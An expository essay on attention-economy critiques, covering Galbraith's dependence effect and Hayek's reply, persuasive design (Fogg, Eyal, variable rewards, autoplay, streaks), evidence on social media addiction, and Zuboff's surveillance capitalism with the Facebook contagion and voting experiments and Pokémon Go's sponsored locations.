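# Engagement-Optimized Technology and Manufactured Desire: The Attention-Economy Critiques and Their Application to Chatbots

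## What does it mean to call a desire manufactured?

The attention economy is the set of markets where firms compete for people's limited attention and earn money from holding it. Social networks, video platforms and many games compete in these markets. Their owners track engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Many also practice engagement optimization, which means choosing designs, content or, in a chatbot, the model's behavior by how much they raise those measures.

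Critics charge that engagement-optimized products create the desire that keeps people using them, a more serious charge than the long-standing complaint that they waste time. If the charge is right, heavy use is poor evidence that these products serve their users well. Writers on persuasive design, meaning interfaces built to change what users do or feel, trace the problem to feeds, buttons and notifications. Shoshana Zuboff traces it to the business of collecting behavioral data to predict and steer people, which she calls surveillance capitalism. The "time well spent" movement contrasts engagement with the goals people hold on reflection. Critics now make the same charges against chatbots, including general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and companion products such as Replika, which offers users a friend or partner. All of these critics need some account of what makes a desire manufactured,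 a question economists were already debating decades before the smartphone.

### How attention becomes revenue

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic explanation of why attention is scarce in a 1971 essay, excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon began with a neighbor's pair of rabbits, which multiply and make lettuce scarce. Information similarly uses up the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

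González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Attention is all they need*, do not accept that attention is a fixed stock. They point out that laboratory searches for an upper limit on mental processing have failed, and that psychologists have found only interference between tasks attempted at the same time. This matters less for the economics than it might seem, because a day has 24 hours whatever the brain's capacity, and an evening spent on one app is not available to another.

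Simon, writing about organizations, argued that a good information system should save its users' attention by absorbing more information than it puts out. Advertising creates the opposite incentive, because a publisher that sells its audience's attention earns more by taking more of it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is an unusually well documented case because of an antitrust suit that the US government lost. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Facebook and Instagram have always been free to users and that Meta auctions spots in their feeds to advertisers. Meta also sets the "ad load", the share of posts that are ads, separately for each user, based on records of how often they click on ads and how much ads discourage them from using the app.

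The revenue of such a business is a product of four numbers:

users × hours per user × ads shown per hour × price per ad

Engagement optimization is mainly used to increase the time users spend on a platform, and showing more ads can reduce that time. The court noted that when Facebook withheld all ads from a small group of users, they spent 7% more time on the platform. The effect appears larger on YouTube, where Lam (2024), in *Advertising-funded Attention Markets and Antitrust*, estimated that one additional ad break cuts a video's viewership by around 14%.

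A rough calculation shows how much Meta might earn from an hour of a user's attention. Meta took in $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and had 3.64 billion daily users in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If the September figure held for all 92 days of the quarter, that is about $17.32 per person, or 19 cents a day. Internal Meta documents shown to jurors projected that daily Instagram use would reach 46 minutes per user by 2026, up from 40 in 2023, as the Daily Journal reported in *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. If, for illustration, the average person spends 46 minutes a day on all of Meta's apps together, an hour of attention brings in about 25 cents. At two hours a day, it brings in about 9 cents.

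These amounts are tiny per person, but at the 46-minute rate, one more minute a day from every user would be worth about $15 million a day, or over $5 billion a year. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes the extra minute earns as much as the average one. According to MLex (2026), Tessa Lyons, an Instagram vice president, told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Meta earns less as a session goes on because the ads become fewer and staler. Lyons also denied that Instagram's algorithm maximizes time spent. She was the first defense witness in a trial about that question, but her point about diminishing returns is plausible. If it is right, a company has reason to prefer frequent visits, which are also a form of engagement, to long ones.

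Gentzkow (2013), in *Trading Dollars for Dollars*, used this established method, dividing American advertising revenue by hours of use to get a "price of attention" for each medium. In 2012, television earned 26 cents per hour of use, the internet 68 cents and printed newspapers $1.57. Online newspapers earned $4.24, probably because their readers were richer and better educated and the sites could target ads more precisely.

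Evans (2020), in *The Economics of Attention Markets*, thinks users get a very good bargain when they exchange their time for ad-supported content. Evans estimated that American adults would spend more than 500 billion hours on such content in 2019, and valued it in the trillions of dollars by pricing those hours at what people gave up to spend them. Evans adds that direct studies of how much consumers value online media give figures of the same order. But the calculation assumes that if people spend an hour on something, it must be worth an hour to them. If the product also makes people want to spend the hour, their choice is weaker evidence of its value than it seems. People suspected products of creating the desires they satisfy long before the internet.

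### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the suspicion its standard form in "The Dependence Effect," a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith 1958). He challenged the belief that a rich country should keep producing more goods because its people keep wanting them. Economists could not refute that belief by saying that the wants of the rich are less pressing than those of the poor, since nobody can compare the pain of hunger with the pain of envying a neighbor's new car. Galbraith therefore made a different argument, which is roughly as follows.

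1. The case for more production rests on the urgency of the wants that it satisfies.
2. That case holds only if the wants arise independently of the production.
3. In an affluent society many of them do not. Production creates wants passively, when people see what others have and wish to keep up, and actively, when producers pay for advertising and salesmanship.
4. For those wants, satisfying them cannot justify the production. It "only fills a void that it has itself created."

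Galbraith imagines a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and each shirt stirs them to greater effort, he might ask whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith objected to this cycle, in which satisfying wants creates more of them, and not to strange or frivolous wants. He allowed that one could make an admirable case for satisfying even immoral ones. He concluded only that economists can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, because they may be just as well off at a lower one.

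The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in 1961. His paper *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* grants nearly all of the factual premise. Hayek agrees that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he argues that this tells us nothing about what the learned wants are worth. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself" in Galbraith's sense. Schools try to instill a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it. If a want counts for little because its supplier helped create it, then all of literature and music counts for little too.

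Hayek's other objection concerns control. Galbraith wrote that wants are "dependent on" production or are its "fruits", and Hayek thought these phrases let readers suppose that producers *determine* what people want. Each producer is one influence among many, competing with rivals and with the example of friends and neighbors. What later happened to one of Galbraith's favorite examples supports Hayek. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that, for most people, the proper shape of a car would be whatever the car makers decreed. General Motors then held about half the American market, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half, according to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*.

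Hayek is right that a person who learned to want something from other people, or even from its seller, may be right to want it. But his best example, a school that creates a taste for poetry, does not refute all of Galbraith's case. A defense of creating that taste has to appeal to something beyond the school's satisfying it, perhaps that readers are glad of the taste later, or that it enlarges their lives. Otherwise any want would be worth creating as long as someone went on to supply it. So satisfying a want cannot by itself count as a benefit when the same process produced the want. Likewise, critics of manufactured desire have to name a fault beyond the desire's social origin.

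Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer really could determine what consumers will want. In 1961 a magazine advertiser showed every reader the same page, whereas Meta adjusts its feed and ad load to the individual. Whether that comes close to determining wants is an empirical question. Meta still has rivals, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its favor because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time. Users can freely leave Instagram for TikTok, but Hayek counted on rival influences to offset one another, and it is less clear that they do when all the rivals profit from holding attention.

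### Revealed and reflective preference

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. This assumption, called revealed preference, is useful because people give something up when they choose, but not when they say what they want. An observer who relies on choices also need not tell others what is good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the assumption simply in court, as California Insider reported in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*: "if something is valuable, people will do it more." But people often do more of what they wish they did less. A man who plans to be asleep by eleven and watches videos until one has revealed a preference for videos. His reflective preference, meaning what he wants for himself when he stops to consider it, is for sleep. Researchers can study reflective preferences by asking people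 beforehand or afterwards, or by offering them a way to bind themselves, such as a lock on the phone. These methods can mislead, since people give socially acceptable answers to surveys and tired people regret evenings they enjoyed. But if the man sets the lock, that is also a choice, so his choices are evidence for both preferences.

### Four senses of manufactured desire

Philosophers since Herbert Marcuse, who wrote of "false needs", have looked for a general test of whether a desire is a person's own. Much of the dispute over technology does not need such a test, because critics who call a desire manufactured usually mean one of four more specific things. Each requires different evidence, and total hours of use cannot settle any of them, since people would also spend more hours on a product if it were good.

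A *created want*, in Galbraith's sense, is one that would not exist without the seller's efforts. For example, a child who has never thought about plastic dinosaurs sees an advertisement for a set of twelve and now wants them all. To show that a want was created, a researcher would have to compare people exposed to the seller's efforts with similar people who were not, and find the want only in the first group. Higher sales are not enough evidence, because advertising may only move buyers from one brand to another. Whether a want counts as created also depends on how it is described. The advertisement created the child's wish for these dinosaurs, but not the wish to play or to have what other children have. And as Hayek argued, proving that a want was created does not settle whether anything is wrong with it.

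In a case of *impulse against judgment*, the seller triggers an existing impulse so that people act against their reflective preference. For example, a shopper who has decided to cut down on sugar sees a rack of chocolate at the checkout and buys a bar. Good evidence combines a record of what the shopper wanted on reflection, ideally taken before the temptation, with an experiment in which moving the rack changes what people buy but not their considered view. Regret alone is weaker evidence, since people also regret choices that nobody pushed them into.

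*Altered preference* means a lasting change in what someone wants, produced because it benefits the system that produces it. Suppose a yogurt maker adds a little more sugar each year because the sweeter batches sell better, and after some years its customers find plain yogurt sour. The company could change their tastes this way without intending to, just by keeping whatever sells. This sense is the hardest to prove. A researcher would have to measure tastes before and after, with a comparison group, since tastes drift anyway, and show that the change persists away from the product. The researcher would also need evidence that the process favored this change because it made money. Asking customers what they want on reflection, the natural check in the checkout case, may not reveal the change, because they now sincerely prefer the sweeter yogurt.

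A *substitute for a need* is a product that responds to something a person really lacks but leaves the need unmet, so the person keeps coming back. Someone short of sleep drinks coffee late in the afternoon, lies awake that night and wants more coffee the next day. The desire for rest is genuine, and coffee does relieve the tiredness for an hour or two, so someone surveyed right after drinking it would say they were satisfied. To show that a desire is manufactured in this sense, researchers have to measure the need itself over weeks, by checking whether sleep improves or, for a product that offers company, whether loneliness falls. They also need an experiment, or something close to one, because tired people drink more coffee and lonely people seek more company whether or not the product makes matters worse.

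## How are apps designed to keep people using them?

People teach and sell persuasive design and write manuals about it, so critics do not have to guess how it is meant to work. Two of its best-known teachers are B. J. Fogg, who founded the Behavior Design Lab at Stanford University, and Nir Eyal, a writer who previously worked in video games and online advertising. Both explain in some detail how to get a person to do something, and Eyal also explains how to get them to do it again. Researchers have tested the effectiveness of only some parts of the method.

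### Fogg's behavior model and Eyal's hook

Fogg's formula B = MAP means that a behavior happens when motivation, ability and a prompt come together at the same moment, according to the model's official page, *Fogg Behavior Model*. If the behavior does not happen, at least one of them is missing. Motivation is how much the person wants to do the thing, and ability is how easy it is for them. The prompt, which Fogg used to call a trigger, is the cue to do it now, such as a notification or a button. Motivation and ability can make up for each other. People will fill in a long form to get a passport, and they will tap on something they barely care about if one tap is all it takes. This is useful to designers because it is easier to remove a step than to make people want something more.

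The model is hard to refute as a scientific theory, because one can always blame a failure on too little motivation. It works better as a checklist, and companies have paid for it as one. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg was holding persuasive-technology "boot camps" at his home for $1,599 a person, and that a recent one had sold out in less than two days. The same checklist applies to reminders to open a game and reminders to eat vegetables. Some of Fogg's designs were at the time in a clinical trial of whether text messages could help college students eat better.

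Fogg's formula covers a single act, but Eyal wanted to explain why people come back. He describes a cycle of four steps that he calls the hook: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment. In *The Hooked Model*, an essay on his blog Nir and Far, he follows an imaginary user named Barbra through one session. Barbra sees a relative's photo of rural Pennsylvania in her Facebook feed. She is planning a trip there with her brother, so she clicks on the photo and lands on Pinterest, a site for collecting images that she has never visited. In Fogg's terms, Barbra already had the motivation, the photo was the prompt, and clicking required almost no ability. She has now completed the first two steps of Eyal's cycle, the trigger and the action.

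On Pinterest, Barbra finds the picture she came for along with many others, some dull and some lovely. This mix is the variable reward. Each scroll also fits Fogg's model of behavior, since the next picture may be better, reaching it takes one movement of the thumb, and its top edge is already showing. After forty-five minutes, Barbra starts to save pictures she likes and follow other users, which is the investment. Her collection gives her a reason to return and gives Pinterest data about her taste, which the company can use to make the next trigger more tempting.

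Eyal argues that after enough passes through the cycle, a feeling alone can start it, without a photo or an email. In a talk at Singapore Management University, he described these internal triggers as uncomfortable states, such as boredom, loneliness and stress, that people want to escape. They open the product they associate with relief "with little or no conscious thought."

Eyal calls this process manufacturing desire, though by his own account the hook attaches a product to a feeling the person already had. It therefore creates a want in Galbraith's sense only if the want is for Pinterest in particular. His list of internal triggers suggests a more troubling possibility: an app could respond to loneliness with something that leaves people just as lonely, and so take the place of what they need. Eyal offers no evidence for or against this, and he does not say whether Barbra enjoyed her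 45 minutes or had meant to spend only five.

### Variable rewards and the slot machine

Eyal explains the third step with a refrigerator. Nobody keeps opening the door to see the light come on, but people might if a different treat appeared each time. The idea goes back to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained rats and pigeons to press levers or peck at disks for food and varied the rule for delivering it. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of presses, such as every tenth. On a variable-ratio schedule, it comes after ten presses on average, but it may come on the next press or only after thirty. Animals on a variable ratio press fast and keep pressing long after the food has stopped, which psychologists call resistance to extinction, as Medical Xpress explains. An animal used to food on every tenth press has a sign by the eleventh that something has changed,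 while one used to long gaps without food does not.

Critics often say that apps reward people on a variable-ratio schedule. That fits scrolling, where every swipe has some chance of turning up something good. Checking for messages follows what Skinner called a variable-interval schedule, because messages arrive when friends send them, however often one looks. The review *Citizens Versus the Internet* likewise describes messages and likes as rewards that come at irregular intervals. It also notes that Jonathan Badeen, a cofounder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that behaviorist research inspired its algorithms. Eyal observes on Nir and Far that the urge to check email goes away once people have opened everything and no mystery remains.

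Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as Skinner's animals responded to food. They analyzed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and of three forums about fashion and gardening. In learning theory, an animal that gets rewards at a higher average rate should respond sooner, because it misses more reward by waiting. Users posted sooner when they received likes at a higher rate. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes fitted the timing of their posts better than a model in which each person has a fixed pace. In a subsequent experiment with 176 people on a simulated social media site, changing the rate of likes changed how quickly people posted.

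This is good evidence that likes encourage posting, but much weaker evidence for the slot machine comparison, because Lindström and colleagues tested the average rate of reward, not its unpredictability. They also studied posting, while most of the worry is about scrolling. A person who posts more when others respond also isn't necessarily acting against their own judgment.

The slot machine comparison draws most on the work of the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent 15 years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas. Princeton University Press's summary of her book *Addiction by Design* describes a trancelike state that players call the "machine zone", in which worries, other people and even the body fade from awareness. Some of the gamblers she met played for 24 or even 48 hours without a break. The industry designs its machines, chairs and casino floors for what it calls "time on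 device".

Schüll found that gamblers in the zone play to keep playing. Some told her that winning a jackpot annoyed them because it interrupted the game. If so, the usual explanation based on variable rewards is incomplete, because the hope of a prize cannot be all that keeps them playing. An unbroken rhythm seems to matter at least as much.

In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), Schüll names four features that slot machines share with many apps: people use them alone, the supply never ends, the pace is fast, and the reward is always close to what the person wants but never quite it. The psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow explains the last feature by saying that apps work out what users hope to find and then withhold it. He cites no experiment for this, and a feed that puts its best guess of what users want at the top would do the opposite. But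 that guess is often wrong, which may feel much the same to users as having what they want withheld.

The comparison has other limits. Slot machines take money with every spin and on average return less than they take, whereas a feed takes time and may contain a message from a relative. Schüll also learned about the zone mostly from people who were deep in it. Her fieldwork shows what that state is like and how an industry set out to produce it, but not how many phone users reach it.

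### Features that make it harder to stop

If continuity keeps people using something, then endings matter a lot. People have to decide whether to go on when they reach the last page of a newspaper or the credits of a television episode.

Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the end of the page, so there is "no natural stopping point," as Schüll told Michigan Public. Older websites showed perhaps twenty posts and then a link that the reader had to click to see the next twenty. In Fogg's terms, infinite scroll raises ability, because the reader only has to keep scrolling to see more.

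Autoplay lets people keep watching without doing anything. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) describes how it works on Netflix, where it is on by default. As the credits begin, a button for the next episode appears, and the episode starts if the viewer does nothing for five seconds. Each episode still ends, but viewers now have to act if they want to stop there.

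Notifications reach people who have stopped using an app and are doing something else, supplying the prompt that Fogg's model calls for. An app can send one whenever the person seems likely to respond, based on its records. A notification that a friend has replied is useful, but one about a stranger's first post in a while mainly serves to get the person to open the app again.

Streaks make an app harder to leave. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and the count goes back to zero if either misses a day. The longer the streak, the worse it feels to lose it, although the three-hundredth picture may be no better than the third. In a 2018 news report carried by University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, Schüll groups streaks with photo feeds and mobile games as "ludic loops", cycles of uncertainty, anticipation and feedback. The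 label seems wrong for streaks, since users know what will happen to the count tomorrow. Streaks work through the fear of losing something, and Eyal would count them as investment. Someone who has resolved to practice Spanish every day may welcome that pressure.

### How tests and ranking scores select features

A company can adopt such a feature without anyone there understanding why it works or intending harm. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. If the new version raises the chosen measure, the company adopts it.

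These tests can be very large. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system from the start of the experiment, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. A test that large can detect effects far too small for any one user to notice, and a company can build on each of them. Netflix makes most of its money from subscriptions, so companies that sell ads are not the only ones with an incentive to raise engagement.

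Tests also shape what a feed shows. A feed usually orders posts by a ranking score, a weighted sum of the reactions that the software predicts. A simple version for videos would be:

score = 1 × chance of a click + 5 × chance of a like + *w* × expected minutes watched

The weights determine how much each reaction counts. Suppose a man who wants to learn to cook opens an app that can show him either a lesson on chopping onions or the first part of a prank. The numbers here are invented.

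| Video | Chance of a click | Chance of a like | Expected minutes | Score if *w* = 0.2 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion lesson | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Prank, part one | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 1.30 |

The lesson comes first when minutes have the lower weight. An engineer then tries the higher weight on half of the users, and the prank moves to the top. Those users spend 50.2 minutes a day on the app and the others spend 50.0, so the company adopts the higher weight. Ten changes of that size would bring the average to about 52 minutes if their effects compound. Nobody decided to show pranks to people who want to cook, but the team did decide to judge the test by minutes, and neither the score nor the test measures what the man would have chosen on reflection.

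Real scores have many more terms, and Tessa Lyons of Instagram denied in court that its algorithm maximizes time spent. That may be literally true, since a weighted sum of several terms does not maximize any one of them. But the choice of what to recommend can still lengthen sessions. A user study for *WatchLens* (2026) changed only the recommendations on the page where a video plays, keeping the feed, the interface and a stock of 1,000 short videos the same. When the software chose recommendations by similarity, sessions grew longer, and total watch time rose by the largest proportion.

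### What happens when researchers change one feature

Schaffner and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on a single feature, Netflix's autoplay. They recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and randomly assigned half of them to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare the study period with the six months before it. At the start, participants watched an average of about 50 minutes a day.

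The people without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. Schaffner and colleagues found no clear change in the time between sessions, which suggests that autoplay prolongs a visit without bringing people back sooner. One participant said that having to start each episode made it obvious that they were on their third.

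Both groups watched more than usual during the study, probably because it reminded them of Netflix, so the 21 minutes is the difference between two increases. Part of that difference may come from episodes that played while participants slept. The records include everything Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching, and several participants said they fell asleep to it. Episodes keep playing after a viewer falls asleep if autoplay is on, but stop if it is off.

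It is also unclear whether the extra viewing went against anyone's judgment. Before the study, 84% of participants agreed that they watched a reasonable amount, and 95% felt in control of how long they watched. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, often because they did not want to get up and find the remote. About a third planned to leave it off. For that third, autoplay seems to have mildly favored impulse over judgment, since they had kept the default until the study made them try something else. For the others, it looks more like a convenience that also increases viewing.

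An experiment on notifications is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) includes a Netflix test on about 2,000 members, who each had some chance every day of receiving a message, such as a reminder that a show was out. Over about a week, the messages strongly increased engagement. But people who have been waiting for a show want to know when it is out, so engagement would also rise if the reminders were helping them.

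A design can also give people a greater sense of control without reducing the time they spend. Lukoff (2022), in *Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces*, built an app for watching YouTube videos that let people switch between a screen that opens with recommendations and one that opens with a search box. Among 46 American users, the search screen gave people a greater sense of control over their use, but they spent no less time in the app. A company that measured only time spent would have had no reason to prefer either screen. Lukoff also found that most of the goals people had for their YouTube use were about watching better things rather than watching less.

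### Is it addiction?

Critics often go further and call these products addictive. Meta and Google dispute the word and are appealing two verdicts that found social media companies liable for harm to children. Addiction ordinarily means a cluster of symptoms, including cravings, withdrawal, trouble controlling use, and continued use despite harm. Gambling is the only behavior not involving a drug that American psychiatry officially recognizes as an addiction. The fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, moved gambling disorder into the same category as drug and alcohol disorders, a change that Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, calls an important step for addiction science. Neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, lists an addiction to social media.

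Nature Asia's press release *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood's survey of 380 American adults who use Instagram, a roughly representative sample. 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the press is partly responsible for the overestimate. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American news articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

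Two percent of 380 is about eight people, so the true share could easily be twice as high or half as high. The share also depends on where researchers set the cutoff. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5% of the sample reached a standard questionnaire's cutoff for problematic use, while 18.1% had one of the symptoms, a high preoccupation with social media. The participants in Anderson and Wood's survey averaged 44 years old. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), wants it repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most. In the same article, the researcher Esther Rincón says clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school, although patients rarely come in complaining of Instagram itself.

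"Addiction" is probably the wrong word for what most adults experience, and the right one, or close to it, for a small minority. That doesn't fully clear the designers, because Anderson and Wood attribute heavy use to habit instead, and Eyal teaches companies to build habits. People can act out of habit against their better judgment without craving anything.

### Can users learn control?

Eyal replies to the critics that habit-forming design can also do people good, and that consumers can protect themselves from harmful designs by learning how they work. Anderson and Wood's research gives him some support. In a second sample of 824 Instagram users, they had some people think of their own use as an addiction before answering questions. These people felt less in control than the others, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Telling users that they are helpless may therefore make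 it harder for them to control their use.

The practical advice is also sound, though limited. Martín-María passes on three suggestions, each of which reverses part of Fogg's model. Turning off notifications removes the prompt, putting the phone out of sight makes the action harder, and setting the screen to shades of gray makes the reward duller.

Eyal's remedy depends on understanding, but in his own theory a well-made hook works with little or no conscious thought. Knowing about variable rewards may not help a tired person at midnight. Nearly all the Netflix viewers felt in control of their time, but fewer than one in five kept track of how many episodes they watched. Control seems more realistic when people can change a setting once, in advance, instead of having to resist each evening, but then they depend on the company to provide the setting. Netflix introduced autoplay in 2016 and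 a way to turn it off in 2020. When Schaffner and colleagues ran their experiment three years later, users could turn autoplay off only in a web browser, although 92% of the participants watched on a television. Earlier research had also found that many users did not know the setting existed.

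## Do surveillance companies change behavior or only predict it?

Netflix can autoplay the next episode without knowing anything about the viewer, and infinite scroll also works the same way on everyone. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, is more concerned with how companies use what they know about people. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that technology companies have moved from predicting what people will do to deciding it. If she is right, producers may now be able to determine what people want, which was Hayek's condition for accepting Galbraith's conclusions.

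### From spare data to steered behavior

Zuboff's account starts at Google around 2001. Google kept records of people's searches and used them to improve its search engine, so users got back the value of the data they gave away. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the same records to predict which ads a person would click. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus" and credits it with raising Google's revenue from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

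Companies turn the surplus into predictions and sell them to advertisers and other businesses. Better predictions earn more, so companies gather more data, and more kinds of it, from phones, cars and home speakers. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. In *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, a sympathetic review of the book, the law professor Skinner-Thompson describes this last step as making behavior certain.

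One of Zuboff's examples does not quite fit the sequence. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2018, a service called "loyalty prediction" identified customers who were likely to switch brands, so that advertisers could reach them before they switched. An advertiser that buys such a prediction hopes to make it false. It is paying to change customers' behavior, and it uses the prediction to choose which customers to target.

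Zuboff names three ways of intervening in people's behavior, which the glossary *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff* defines. *Tuning* uses cues that people hardly notice, at a well-chosen time and place. For example, a phone might show a runner a "buy" button just as their endorphins rise. *Herding* removes people's alternatives by controlling their surroundings, as when a car's engine shuts off because the insurance payment is late. *Conditioning* rewards people on a schedule, as Skinner rewarded his pigeons.

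All three threaten what Zuboff calls the "right to the future tense". Someone who says "I will visit my sister on Sunday" assumes that the visit is still up to them. Zuboff thinks companies violate this right when they settle such choices in advance by means people cannot see. She claims both that the companies have great power over behavior and that they hide their use of it, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

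### Prediction can look like influence

Suppose a shoe seller pays to show the same ad to two people. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Chance of buying without the ad | Chance of buying with the ad | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the shoes in an online basket | 60% | 60% | none |
| Has never heard of the seller | 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point |

A company that is good at finding people who would buy a pair of shoes anyway can truthfully report that 60% of those who saw its ad bought them. But an ad changes behavior only if it leads people to buy shoes they wouldn't otherwise have bought. To tell prediction from influence, researchers need an experiment that withholds the ad from some people at random. Two of Zuboff's main cases are experiments of roughly this kind, which Facebook ran on its own users.

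### The Facebook experiments

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from people's feeds to see whether their own posts would change. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

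When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything they wrote, or one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When Facebook hid negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer and his coauthors conclude that emotions spread through the network. But they only counted words, and someone who sees a gloomy feed may avoid posting about a holiday out of tact rather than sadness.

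Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words in total, a result more relevant to the attention economy. A company that ranked posts by engagement would therefore have a reason to keep positive posts in the feed, whether or not anyone there cared how users felt.

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe the voting experiment in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million users saw a banner that encouraged them to vote, with a button for telling friends that they had voted and the faces of friends who had clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the banner without faces, and another 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers then checked public voting records. The banner with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about one person in 250, while the banner without faces had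 no measurable effect.

The banner was at the top of the feed and asked people to vote, so Zuboff is wrong to call this attempt to influence voting subliminal. But Facebook did hide the experiment, in which users took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

One person in 250 is a small average effect, but it can still add up to a large total:

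total effect = average effect × number of people reached

For 60 million people, this gives 234,000 additional voters. Bond and colleagues estimated 60,000, because they counted the effect only on people they could match to voting records. They also estimated that the banner brought out 280,000 close friends of people who saw it, but that number is less certain. Each close friend who saw the banner appeared to raise a person's probability of voting by 0.22 percentage points, and random variation alone could have produced an apparent effect of up to about 0.17 points. The two estimates add up to 340,000 votes, about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

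The result held up moderately well in the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) found turnout of 74.08% among people assigned to receive Facebook's messages and 73.91% among those who were not, a difference that could easily be chance. When they adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimated effect rose to 0.24 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 additional votes in total.

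For an election, the total number of extra votes matters. Facebook could decide a close race by showing such a reminder only to one party's supporters, although in these experiments it assigned people at random and so favored neither side. For the right to the future tense, the average effect per person matters more, and a company that changes what one person in 250 does is very far from determining what any particular user will do. Neither experiment shows that Facebook manufactured a desire to vote, since many of the extra voters probably already meant to vote and were glad of the reminder.

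### Pokémon Go's paid locations

Zuboff's main example of herding is Pokémon Go, a phone game released in July 2016 by Niantic, a company that began inside Google. Players walk around real streets to catch animated creatures seen through the phone's camera. Businesses could pay to become places where players collect supplies or hold battles. Zuboff describes the players as unwitting pawns in a second, hidden game meant to bring customers to McDonald's and Starbucks.

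Pokémon GO did change where people went. Fortune (2016) reported more than 100 million downloads by that August, along with safety warnings about players who had wandered into dangerous places while looking at their phones. PYMNTS's *Niantic Charges Pokémon GO Sponsors Up To 50 Cents Per Visitor* reported that sponsors paid less than 50 cents for each daily visitor, and estimated that Niantic might have earned between $75 million and $250 million from these fees. Even the higher figure equals only about 25 days of the game's revenue at the rate Fortune reported, more than $10 million a day.

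The estimate rests on about 500 million visits to sponsored locations. Siliconera's *Niantic Shares Details On Revenue Generated By Sponsorship Partners For Pokémon GO* reports that number and says the game brought about 2,000 visitors a day to each of 3,000 McDonald's restaurants in Japan. At that rate, those restaurants alone would have reached 500 million visits in twelve weeks, so the daily number probably dates from when the game was most popular.

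Neither number measures influence. Sponsors paid for visitors who would have come for lunch anyway, and some of the others may have caught a creature and left without buying anything. The best argument that the game manufactured a desire is that some players wanted to go to a particular McDonald's only because of the game, which would be a created want in Galbraith's sense.

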